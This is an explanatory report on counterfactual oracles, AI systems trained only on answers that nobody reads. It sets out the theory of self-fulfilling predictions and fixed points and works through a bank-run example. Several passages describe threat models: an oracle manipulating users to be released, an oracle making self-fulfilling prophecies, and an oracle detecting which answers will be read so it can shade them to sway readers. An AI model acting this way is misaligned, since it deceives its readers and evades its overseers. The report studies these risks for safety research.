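# Which self-fulfilling prediction would an oracle trained on erased answers give once people read it?

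## What is an erasure-trained oracle, and what is a self-fulfilling fixed point?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. The oracles in this report answer with predictions, such as a share price three months from now or the probability of some event. Researchers have proposed oracles as a way to get useful work from a very capable AI while denying it other means of acting on the world.

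The proposal doesn't account for people acting on what they read. A forecast that a bank is likely to fail can make it fail by prompting depositors to withdraw their money. A forecast that a road will be clear can draw enough drivers to congest it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use the term "performativity" for a prediction's influence on what it predicts, which includes both self-fulfilling and self-negating forecasts.

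One response, from AI safety, is to train the oracle only on occasions when nobody sees its answer, so the answer cannot have affected the outcome. An older response, from 1950s economics, is to look for an answer that is still right after its publication has influenced the outcome. The two approaches can give different numbers for the same question, and the second often gives several.

### Training on answers that nobody reads

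In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from a deliberately pessimistic scenario. Suppose engineers have confined a system perfectly, so that its answers are its only channel to the outside, but it is arbitrarily intelligent and outputs whatever earns it the most reward. They assume that at least one possible output would eventually lead its users to release it, through trickery, blackmail or some subtler chain of events, and that release brings the maximum reward. The system therefore outputs the answer that frees it, whether or not that answer is true. Nobody knows how realistic this is. They assume the worst because a solution to the hardest case gives some assurance about the easier ones.

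This problem can arise even if the oracle never escapes. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle evaluated on predictive accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable through its answers, and one way to do that is to make a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Destroying every answer unread would be safe but useless, because the system would have no reason to answer well and nobody would learn anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle has only a few of its answers destroyed unread, and it is scored only on those. For example, the oracle might be asked whether a certain bank will suffer a run this month, meaning that depositors rush to withdraw their money. One round, or episode, goes as follows.

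1. The users put the question to the oracle.
2. The oracle outputs a probability, which goes into a sealed store.
3. A random device erases the answer with some small probability.
4. If the device spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only afterwards do people see the answer, and they may act on it. This is a read episode.
5. If the device erases the answer, no person ever sees it. The month passes, an automatic system records whether the run took place, compares that with the stored answer and gives the oracle its score. This is an erased episode.

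In symbols, the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's output, F is the quantity it has to predict, S is a score for accuracy, and I_E equals 1 if the erasure E happens and 0 if it does not. The factor I_E does most of the work. Whatever people do after reading an answer, the oracle's reward for that episode is zero, so an answer that talks its readers into something earns nothing. In an erased episode the answer has no readers, so the outcome cannot depend on it: E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o. With a suitable score S, the reward is then highest when o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody sees the answer. For an event that either happens or does not, this is simply a probability. Call it the erased-case answer.

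The argument works only if the automatic scorer can't be manipulated. There must also be an outcome to score against when the answer is erased, which limits the questions people can usefully ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which yields useful information only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, reformulates the idea without rewards, for a system that predicts the next item in a sequence of observations. The predictor gives its best estimate of the next observation, assuming that a signal meaning "erased" has just arrived. An ordinary predictor with an audience has to find a number that is still the best estimate after the audience has seen it. Armstrong notes that the counterfactual version has "no loops in the definition".

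Wei Dai (2019) describes the design in ordinary machine-learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. "Erasure" means that the random device has picked this episode for training. The oracle's output stays isolated until the correct label exists, and training never stops, so that the oracle can keep up with a changing world. Dai quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on why the draw should come after the answer. If the learner cannot predict which episodes the device will pick, there can be no noticeable difference between the training data and the rest. This is a strong guarantee about what reaches the oracle before it answers, but it leaves open whether training on erased episodes also settles what a learned predictor outputs when it has every reason to expect readers.

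### Scores that favour honest reports

The score must be suitable because some reasonable-looking scores reward dishonesty. Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.3 when nobody publishes a forecast (a figure invented for this example), and the oracle's score is the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it gives a run probability p, it scores p if there is a run and 1 − p if there is not. Its expected score is 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p), or 0.7 − 0.4p, which is highest at p = 0, so the oracle does best by declaring a run impossible instead of reporting 0.3.

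A proper scoring rule removes this distortion. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of a report p when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if any report other than q does worse. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work mainly with two examples. The logarithmic score pays the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome; it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. The quadratic score pays twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. For a run that either happens or does not, this comes to

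- 2p − p² − (1 − p)² if the run happens,
- 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if it does not.

Averaging the two with weights q and 1 − q and comparing the result with the score of an honest report gives a neat expression for the cost of misreporting:

S(q, q) − S(p, q) = 2(p − q)².

The penalty is zero at p = q and grows with the square of the error. On an erased episode of the bank question, where q = 0.3, the honest report of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.58. Reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would have expected scores of 0.50, 0.40 and −0.14, respectively. An oracle that has learned well from erased episodes will therefore report about 0.3 on them.

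All this assumes that the true probability q stays fixed as the report p varies, which erasure ensures. Once people read the answer, q may change with p, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the report with the highest expected score is then in general not honest. Defining an honest report in that situation requires another idea.

### The reaction function

Let the reaction function f(p) be the true probability of the event once the oracle has announced the probability p. For tomorrow's weather it is flat, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. For a bank run it mostly rises, because alarming forecasts alarm depositors. For congestion on a road it falls. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) attributes the difference to two types of people: "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Bank runs are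 typical among trackers, and traffic jams are typical among hermits.

The function f depends on how many people see the forecast and how much they believe it, so the same forecast from a less trusted source would have a different f. When the forecaster is unsure about other influences on the outcome, Oesterheld and colleagues average over them to get f(p).

A fixed point is an answer p with

f(p) = p.

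If the oracle announces a fixed point, the event's true probability becomes the number announced. Oesterheld and colleagues judge honesty by how close a prediction is to a fixed point, because a reader needs to know how likely the event is after the announcement. If the announced p can be far from that probability, f(p), a reader who hears "20 percent" learns almost nothing about how likely the event now is.

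Social scientists once seriously questioned whether such answers exist. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority would change the behaviour it described and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon replied in a separate paper the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. They distinguished private predictions, which have no effect because nobody else hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can come true even though it changes the course of events. Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters to the predicted winner or to the underdog. All three concluded that if the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the prediction, at least one correct public prediction exists.

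For a single probability, the proof is short. Since f(p) always lies between 0 and 1, the gap f(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0, and zero or negative at p = 1. Because the gap is continuous, it must be zero at some p, and there f(p) = p. This is the intermediate value theorem, the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts over many outcomes. In Simon's picture of it, retold by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, you cannot draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil, leaving the square or touching the rising diagonal.

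Without continuity, there may be no self-fulfilling forecast. Imagine a government that guarantees all deposits as soon as the published probability of a run reaches 0.5, and suppose that a run then has probability 0.1 with the guarantee and 0.7 without it. No single forecast is right, because any forecast below 0.5 leaves the true probability at 0.7, and any forecast of 0.5 or more lowers it to 0.1. A forecaster who announced 0.49 about two times in three and 0.5 otherwise would see runs about 49 percent of the time, which matches the average forecast, though each individual forecast would still be wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses randomised forecasts to obtain guarantees of this averaged kind without assuming continuity. The fact that people come in whole numbers is less of a problem for continuity when the forecast is a probability.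 The number of votes or withdrawals cannot change continuously, but the chance that enough depositors queue to cause a run can still vary smoothly with the forecast.

*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studies the question in a richer setting, a general model of exchange under uncertainty. It finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

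Proving that a correct public prediction exists also doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera stresses that to compute it in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Perdomo partly addresses this problem with a learner that starts without knowing how people react. It publishes forecasts, observes what follows, and arrives at a randomised forecasting rule that matches outcomes on average across a chosen family of statistical tests. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. Perdomo also warns that a forecast can match the outcome without being informative, which applies to fixed points generally. For example, if publishing a forecast of 0.5 makes an otherwise foreseeable event as random as a coin toss, the forecast matches perfectly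 but tells readers very little.

### One fixed point or several, stable or unstable

Brouwer's theorem promises at least one fixed point and puts no ceiling on the number. A second theorem, Banach's, supplies a condition under which there is exactly one. Suppose there is a constant L smaller than 1 such that

|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L · |p − q| for all p and q.

Changing the announcement by some amount changes the true probability by at most L times that amount, where L is below 1. If p and q were both fixed points, the left side would equal |p − q|, and |p − q| ≤ L · |p − q| is only possible if p = q. A smooth f meets the condition if its slope stays between −L and L everywhere. So if people respond only mildly to forecasts, there is only one self-consistent answer. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a continuous f that decreases, however steeply, also meets the rising diagonal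 only once.

Slope matters in a second way. Suppose the forecaster announces a number, learns the probability that results, announces that probability next time, and carries on in this fashion. At a fixed point p* the process stands still. Start it a small distance d away, and the next announcement lands at

f(p* + d) ≈ p* + f′(p*) · d,

where f′(p*) is the slope of f at p*. Each round multiplies the error by about that slope. If the slope lies between −1 and 1, the error dies away and the fixed point is stable. If the slope is greater than 1 or less than −1, the error grows and the fixed point is unstable. A negative slope also throws the error from one side to the other at each step. A road whose congestion responds to forecasts with a slope of −1.5 has a single correct forecast, and a forecaster who tries to reach it by this method will overshoot further every day.

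Stability in this sense is a property of the repeated correction procedure. An unstable fixed point is as accurate as a stable one, provided the forecaster announces it exactly. "Performatively stable" has a different meaning in the performative prediction literature. It describes a forecast that remains best for the data it gives rise to, so fixed points qualify whatever their slope.

### A bank run with three correct forecasts

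Oesterheld and colleagues supply a case with more than one fixed point, in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product on the right vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so f(p) = p at those three values. At any other value, the announced probability differs from the true one. For example, announcing 0.5 makes the true probability 0.476, and announcing 0.7 makes it 0.718. The curve rises except for a negligible dip for announcements below about 0.007. Its slope peaks at about 1.245, near p = 0.53, so Banach's condition narrowly fails. Several self-fulfilling forecasts can therefore exist even if the public doesn't react very strongly to announcements.

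| Fixed point | Slope of f there | An announcement 0.01 too high gives | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.104 | yes |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | 0.612 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.906 | yes |

So the same bank, with the same depositors, has a 10 percent chance of a run if the paper prints 10 percent and a 90 percent chance if it prints 90 percent, which makes either forecast accurate. The middle value, 60 percent, is also accurate if printed, but it is unstable. Printing a figure slightly above 60 percent makes the true probability higher than that figure, and printing one slightly below makes it lower.

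The figure of 0.3 for an unpublished forecast is a separate fact about this bank that can't be read off the curve, because publishing no forecast is different from publishing a particular number. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, also treats the reaction to an oracle that declines to answer as a separate baseline. In the bank example, this baseline is not a fixed point of f, so a forecast of 0.3 stops being accurate once it is published.

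Heitzig thinks there are usually several answers that would remain correct after being announced, and that choosing among them is itself an act. Designers have not settled who or what should choose. In the predictor described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a surrounding program chooses by explicit, audited criteria. The counterfactual oracle has no such program. It was trained only on months in which nobody saw its answer, and in those months 0.3 was the best figure to report for this bank. Now the device has not erased the answer, and the newspaper is about to print it. Will the oracle report 0.3, which was the best answer in training but will be wrong once published, or 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, any of which would come true, or some other figure?

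## Does training on erased episodes determine what the oracle says when it is read?

Training on erased episodes determines what the oracle says when it is read if the model cannot tell, when it answers, whether the device will erase the answer. The newspaper's oracle then learns to report 0.3 and keeps reporting it in the months when the paper prints its forecast. If the model can tell, or if it meets a kind of question that never came up in an erased episode, training does not determine what it says, because several quite different rules fit the training data perfectly.

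### Erasure that the model cannot foresee

Let x stand for everything the model receives before it answers, such as the question, the date, the bank's accounts and any remark about who is waiting for the forecast. The model is a function g that turns x into a probability g(x). Once it has answered, the device erases the answer with probability ε, regardless of x and of the answer. Let

q(x) = P(run | x, erased)

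be the probability of a run in an episode with input x, given that the device erases the answer.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, meaning a penalty for errors, and only erased episodes add to it. If the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for none), the expected loss per episode is

ε × the average over x of [ q(x)(1 − q(x)) + (g(x) − q(x))² ].

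The first term in the brackets reflects how unpredictable the event is, and the model can't reduce it. The second term is zero if g(x) = q(x) and positive otherwise. A flexible enough model can choose g(x) separately for each input, so it minimises the loss by reporting q(x) for every input that occurs. The same report minimises any other strictly proper score.

The argument so far covers only erased episodes, but it extends to read episodes because the model answers before the draw. The model therefore gives one answer for each x, whether that number goes to the automatic scorer or appears in the newspaper. Since the draw ignores x, the erased inputs are a random sample of all inputs, and the model can't follow another rule on some class of questions without raising its expected loss. So the loss minimiser reports q(x) even when people will read the answer.

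q(x) is less mysterious than the word "counterfactual" suggests. Christiano discusses a similar case in *Human in counterfactual loop*, where a machine acts on its prediction of what a human supervisor would have told it to do. A coin with, say, a 0.001 percent chance of heads decides whether anyone actually consults the supervisor. If the machine can't foresee the coin toss, it only has to predict what the supervisor will say given heads, which is an ordinary conditional prediction about rare but real consultations. Similarly, anyone with enough erased months could count how many had bank runs.

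*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls an outcome "forecast-invariant" given a condition A if its probability under A is the same whatever the forecast. In the paper's example, A is whether policy makers impose social distancing during an epidemic. Erasure of the oracle's answer can also serve as A.

Suppose instead that the model has learned to forecast actual events. With ε at 1 percent, the paper prints 99 forecasts in 100, so the model's forecasts assume that people will read them, and it reports a number that will be correct once printed, say 0.1. In erased months the true probability is 0.3, so its expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. A report of 0.3 would have an expected squared error of 0.21. The model's expected error is therefore higher by 0.04 in every erased episode, which is (0.1 −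 0.3)². (The quadratic score described earlier would give twice that penalty, because it counts the error on both outcomes.) If the model had settled on 0.9, the difference would be 0.36. On average, training on each erased month moves the answer back towards 0.3.

Training on historical data creates no such pressure. Suppose the developers use bank records from before the oracle existed. Nobody was reading its forecasts then, so what happened in those months is also what would have happened without readers. A model that forecasts actual events and a model that forecasts unread months both report 0.3 for them, and neither gets an extra penalty. Their forecasts differ only once the newspaper starts printing them. Hudson and Treutlein, who examine historical training in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that erasure training differs because the model keeps making predictions that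 would normally have influenced the world, and learns from the few that did not. They also note that erasure training can be slow and expensive, and that it gives up some chances to learn.

Hospitals already have a version of this problem. Doctors treat patients with high risk scores more intensively, so those patients do better, and a score retrained on them will underestimate the danger. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose retraining only on a held-out group of patients who receive no interventions guided by the score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that the retrained score then continues to predict risk under typical clinical practice, even though doctors will use it to depart from that practice. The score is like an oracle that gives its erased-case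 answer even when people read it. A simple score computed from a patient's records also cannot tell which group the patient is in.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Christiano argues for this guarantee in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, but he thinks the scheme is overkill for most purposes and would be surprised if researchers ever needed cryptographic random numbers to pick their training cases. He values the scheme as evidence that supervised learning can stay reliable with very powerful systems.

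The guarantee covers only the average error, though. Suppose the mean squared gap between g(x) and q(x) is 0.0001 on erased episodes, and therefore on read episodes too. An answer that misses q(x) by 0.2 or more has a squared gap of at least 0.04, so at most 0.0001/0.04, or 0.25 percent, of answers can miss by that much. An oracle that answers 10,000 questions for readers could still miss by 0.2 or more on 25 of them, and those 25 could include the most important questions.

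q(x) describes a world in which people asked for a forecast and got a blank, and their reaction to the blank could affect it. If blanks are extremely rare, people may conclude that something has gone badly wrong and behave strangely, or they may simply ask again. Armstrong raises this in *humans get different counterfactuals* and suggests adding a more common source of blanks. A first gate blocks the signal 1 percent of the time, and a second gate blocks it with some tiny probability ε. People can't tell which gate was responsible, so after a blank they assign a probability of about 1 − 100ε to the first, which is 99.99 percent if ε is one in a million. They treat the blank as a routine nuisance and plan for it, while the AI's counterfactual still refers to the second gate. For the bank, this would help to make 0.3 the probability of a run in a month with an ordinary missing forecast, instead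 of a month in which depositors have started to wonder why the newspaper printed none.

### When the model can tell, or training never got there

If the chance of erasure depends on the input, as ε(x), the part of the loss that the model can influence becomes the average of ε(x)(g(x) − q(x))². The best answer is still q(x) wherever ε(x) is above zero, so a weak cue doesn't change the ideal solution but does weaken the pressure towards it. If forecasts marked "front page" have a 0.01 percent chance of erasure instead of 1 percent, the expected penalty for reporting 0.1 falls from 0.0004 to 0.000004 per episode, and a learner with limited data and capacity may never correct the error. If editors exempt the front page from erasure altogether, ε(x) = 0 and no front-page answer incurs a penalty.

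Cues like this can easily reach the model. The people running the system will be tempted to exempt urgent questions from erasure because they most want to read those answers. A random number generator may be predictable. The timing of the draw also matters. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), the user submits a query and then flips a coin to decide which mode to run the system in, which is harmless only if no trace of the result reaches the model before it answers.

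There is some evidence that current models would pick up a cue without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish evaluations from real use. In the two models it followed through training, the probes already worked to some extent on the base models, and worked much better after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example responses. Yet across six models, more than 93.9 percent of the sampled responses showed no awareness of being under evaluation. Evaluation differs from erasure, and no model can detect a random draw that hasn't happened yet. But if the text does contain a cue, a model's failure to mention it is weak evidence that the model missed it.

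Freezing the model is another way to lose the guarantee. Developers commonly train a system, fix its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and then deploy it. The frozen model still gives the same answer to the same input, but the inputs change after deployment. The dates are later, users phrase questions differently, and the prompt may describe a product with thousands of readers. Christiano notes two familiar weaknesses of this workflow, which are that training data become less relevant over time and that accidental correlations in the data later fail to hold. Continued training on erased episodes would eventually deal with both, although Dai warns that a model may behave very badly while it is still adjusting.

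The derivation doesn't cover new types of question, because q(x) is the best answer only for inputs that can appear in training. Questions never appear in training if the automatic scorer can't record their outcomes.

Rare questions are a subtler problem, because in principle the training distribution includes them. With an erasure probability of 1 percent, the chance that a type of question asked 20 times has never been erased is

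0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being erased, there is an 82 percent chance that the model has had no direct training on a question asked 20 times. The question must be asked 69 times before at least one erasure is more likely than not, or about 69,000 times with Christiano's illustrative probability of 0.001 percent. Raising the erasure probability to 10 percent lowers the chance of no direct training after 20 askings to 12 percent, but readers then lose a tenth of their forecasts. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues study the same trade-off for hospitals, where holding out more patients from a risk score improves the score but leaves more patients without its help. They develop methods for estimating the best size for the held-out group and test them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

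A capable model doesn't need an erased example of every type of question. Christiano remarks that a system which has heard somebody say "please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them. This makes the 82 percent less alarming than it looks. It also means that the model's answer to a rare question depends on which rule it carries over from the common ones, and the loss on the rare question didn't affect which rule that was.

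### Removing an incentive from the objective

The best-known formal argument for the counterfactual oracle uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark an agent's decision and its reward. The agent can have an incentive to influence some part of the world only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that part of the world, to the reward. An ordinary oracle with readers has such a path because its answer affects the world, and the state of the world determines whether the answer was right.

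*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the counterfactual oracle as a "twin network" with two copies of the world. People read the answer and react to it in the actual copy, but the reward depends on how well the answer matches what happens in the other copy, where nobody reads it. No path runs from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, and therefore no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

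*Understanding Agent Incentives* diagrams the procedure with the coin. The diagram for read episodes has no arrows into the reward, and the one for erased episodes has no arrow from the answer to the world, so whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability.

These two pictures differ slightly in when the oracle is rewarded. The twin-network oracle is rewarded for matching the unread world on every question, including those that people read, while the oracle with the coin earns nothing on a question that people read. If its answer is certain to be read, then 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and nonsense all earn zero, and even a rational reward maximiser has no reason to prefer 0.3. If the oracle can't foresee the draw, this difference disappears, because even a 1 percent chance of being scored makes 0.3 the best answer. If it can foresee the draw, the incentive analysis shows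 only that it gains nothing by manipulating its readers, not which answer it will give.

A more general problem is that both diagrams describe an objective, whereas the newspaper uses a trained model. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They call the agent's reward "a kind of fiction" once developers have frozen the system, because the system no longer receives any. They assume that it still acts as if it were optimising the reward it had in training. They also assume that an ordinary supervised system keeps acting after deployment as if its answer did not affect the outcome, whether or not it does. These assumptions may well be right, but they are claims about how a model generalises, and a diagram of the training objective can't establish them.

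An experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how this assumption can fail. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, going to the coin and going to that location had earned the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere.

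Dai includes this among the problems that counterfactual oracles leave unsolved. Developers want a model that minimises its loss on the current episode, assuming it is a training episode, but training may produce a model that optimises something else. One participant in the discussion of Dai's post argues that the model developers want would be "a rather unnatural kind of agent", because it would have to minimise the real error while acting as if it had no causal influence on the correct answer, even if it had some. A system that has no goals and simply computes a conditional probability would be less unnatural, but the incentive diagrams don't guarantee that training will produce one.

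*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* answers a related objection, that a predictor might develop an internal optimiser with goals that training never rewarded. It argues that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss, because the harms in question require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It adds that training has no direct signal favouring dangerous predictors if it never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions. This argument is reasonable for elaborate schemes, but it offers much less protection in the bank example. There, a single forecast of 0.9 is enough to make a run probable, and the forecast is not an error once the newspaper has printed it.

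### Four rules that fit the same data

Suppose the model could tell erased episodes from read ones during training. In an erased month it expects no readers, so the reaction function is irrelevant, and all of the following rules give 0.3:

- **Report the erased-case answer.** Give the probability of a run on the supposition that nobody sees the forecast.
- **Seek consistency.** Adjust the forecast until it matches the expected probability of a run given that forecast.
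- **Maximise the score now.** Give the forecast with the highest expected score on this question, counting its effect on depositors.
- **Maximise the score over time.** Give the forecast that leads to the highest total score, counting its effect on later questions too.

When the model expects the paper to print its answer, the first rule still gives 0.3. Consistency-seeking gives 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The two score-maximising rules may give one of these or some other number, since the best-scoring forecast need not be a fixed point. Under these conditions, the four rules give the same answer on every erased episode, so adding more of these episodes cannot separate them. Only something else about the training process, such as a preference for simpler rules, could favour one rule over another.

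Thin coverage of topics in training is a milder problem than a foreseeable draw. Suppose the draw was random and the model had plenty of questions about banks but none about elections. Training would have penalised consistency-seeking on the bank questions, so only a patched version of that rule would still fit the data, such as "report the erased-case answer about banks and seek consistency about elections". Such a rule is more contrived than one that treats both topics the same way.

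All the rules except the first require an estimate of how people react to forecasts, and erased episodes contain no information about that. The model would have to learn it from other data, such as old records of published forecasts and what followed them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that such records are generally not enough to identify the effect of a forecast. For example, a forecaster who sees a bank's accounts deteriorating will predict a run, but the bad accounts may cause one whether or not anybody reads the prediction. The paper also finds conditions under which the effect can be recovered, so a model might learn to estimate people's reactions well, poorly or not at all. If its estimates are poor, it may try to give a forecast that stays true once people read it and still give one that turns out false.

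Developers could test for the difference directly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes telling a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking what experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A bias towards simple experiments would suggest that the model is choosing outcomes that are easy to predict. The testers then repeat the question, but tell the model that they will ignore its answer. Developers could tell the newspaper's oracle in one prompt that its forecast will be published, and in another that nobody will ever see it. An oracle that reports the erased-case answer gives 0.3 both times. A shift from 0.3 to 0.1 would count against that rule, but wouldn't show which other rule the oracle was following. The test also depends on the model treating what the testers tell it as true.

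### Counterfactual and consequence-blind oracles

Describing an oracle that reports 0.3 as taking no account of its readers conflates two properties that Hudson and Treutlein distinguish. An oracle is counterfactual if its predictions are about a world in which it has no influence, such as the world where the device has erased its answer. It is consequence-blind if, when choosing a prediction, it ignores every kind of relation between that prediction and its model of the world.

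A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but it isn't necessarily blind to the consequences of being read. It has been compared to someone asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight, who knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer to impress friends. An oracle describing the unread month might likewise shade its figure from 0.3 to 0.35 to influence readers, perhaps to get easier questions later. If it can't foresee the draw that decides which episodes are erased, training penalises this, because reporting 0.35 adds 0.0025 to its loss in each erased episode. If it can foresee the draw, it can shade only the answers that will be read and avoid the penalty.

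In the reverse combination, a consequence-blind oracle forecasts the actual world. It may accurately model the newspaper, its readers and even the computer that produces the forecasts, without recognizing that computer as itself. To predict whether there will be a run, it has to work out what "the newspaper's oracle" will print, and that oracle is working out the same thing. The regress may end at a fixed point, though not one selected for its consequences. Alternatively, the oracle may end the regress by using a default guess about what the paper will print. If it guesses 0.5, it reports 0.476, the true probability of a run after an announcement of 0.5.

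Hudson and Treutlein hold that a counterfactual oracle is safer than one that forecasts actual events exactly to the extent that it is also consequence-blind. They consider full blindness ideal but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training procedure that would make it more likely. Erasure changes what the oracle's answers are about, but the model can still understand that people will read them. Removing that understanding would be much harder. Developers would have to find it inside the model and cut it out, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the model could never infer its own existence. Even a fact as basic as "machines can make predictions" might be enough for the model to infer it.

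Even full blindness would determine only how the oracle chooses its answer. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) makes the general point that an agent with no incentive to control something may still affect it systematically, as a side effect of pursuing another objective. Depositors who read 0.3 in the newspaper will react to it regardless of why the oracle gave that number.

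## What happens if the oracle gives its erased-case answer and people read it?

Suppose training has worked as intended and the newspaper prints 0.3. The reaction function then puts the chance of a run at

f(0.3) = 0.3 − 1.5 × (0.2) × (−0.3) × (−0.6) = 0.246.

Without a printed forecast, the chance would have been 30 percent, so printing the figure has calmed depositors a little. The oracle's answer would have been right if nobody had read it, but it is wrong now that people have.

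The error of 0.054 is systematic, and more training on erased episodes will not remove it. It is also small, with a square of about 0.003, and would be hard to spot. If the paper printed the same forecast for the same kind of bank every month, the shortfall in runs would take about 250 months to reach twice its standard error. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* rules out such answers with the standard that the system should release a figure only if the predictor would still give that figure after taking its release into account.

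### The company-profit experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small experiment that separates the two kinds of accuracy. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In an erased episode, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. In a read episode, investors and consumers respond to the forecast, and the company makes 70 percent of its erased-case profit plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. The network learned only from erased episodes.

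As the number of erased episodes grew, the network's mean squared error fell to zero for erased episodes but not for read ones. The error on read episodes remained because the network was predicting what each company would have earned without a published forecast.

The size of the remaining error follows from the set-up. Write b for a company's erased-case profit. If the oracle announces p, the company earns

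f(p) = 0.7b + 0.6p.

Announcing b therefore produces a profit of 1.3b, so the forecast is too low by 0.3b. For example, a company that would have made 6 makes 7.8. If users ask about all the companies equally often, the mean squared error in episodes where people read the answer should level off near 19, or a typical miss of about 4.4 against an average erased-case profit of 12.5.

An accurate public forecast exists. Solving p = 0.7b + 0.6p gives p = 1.75b. For the company with b = 6, the forecast is 10.5, and 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The slope is 0.6 everywhere, so by Banach's theorem this is the only fixed point.

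The erased-case answer thus falls short of the self-fulfilling one by 0.75b, although readers see an error of only 0.3b. With any straight-line reaction of slope s, the visible error is (1 − s) times the distance to the fixed point. When s is close to 1, a forecast can be nearly right and still be far from the fixed point. Something similar happens with the bank, although its reaction isn't a straight line. The forecast of 0.3 misses by 0.054, while the nearest fixed point is 0.2 away.

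### What readers take the number to mean

Both calculations assume that readers react to the number in the same way however the newspaper words it. The bank's f describes what happens when the newspaper announces "the probability of a run is p". The newspaper could instead print "the chance of a run would have been 30 percent if we had published nothing". A depositor who understands this has learned something about the state of the bank but still has to guess what the other readers will do. This kind of statement would have its own reaction function, and the resulting probability could differ from 0.246.

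Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, show that a prediction's effect can depend on how readers interpret its wording. Suppose a caseworker at an employment office reads that a client is at high risk of long-term unemployment. This could mean "unless you intervene" or "whatever you do". A caseworker who wants to help the neediest may assume the first meaning and offer the client a training place, which lowers the risk. Another who worries about wasting public money may assume the second and give the place to a different client, which helps to confirm the prediction.

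People can easily mistake an erased-case answer, which predicts what happens if nobody sees it, for a prediction of what happens if nobody does anything. Zezulka and Genin discuss a model, based on a real study from Pittsburgh, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals had been sending those with asthma straight to intensive care. An oracle trained on erased episodes would learn the same pattern, since doctors who see no forecast still send these patients to intensive care. Its forecast for a patient with asthma would be her risk if doctors treat her as they would have without the forecast. A doctor who thinks her risk is low however she is treated may send her home.

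Zezulka and Genin want forecasters to report two figures, one for each course of action, which would remove the ambiguity. But an oracle that learns only from erased episodes would see very few asthmatic patients whom the hospital had sent home, so its figure for that choice would be based on little evidence.

### Readers who correct the answer and ask again

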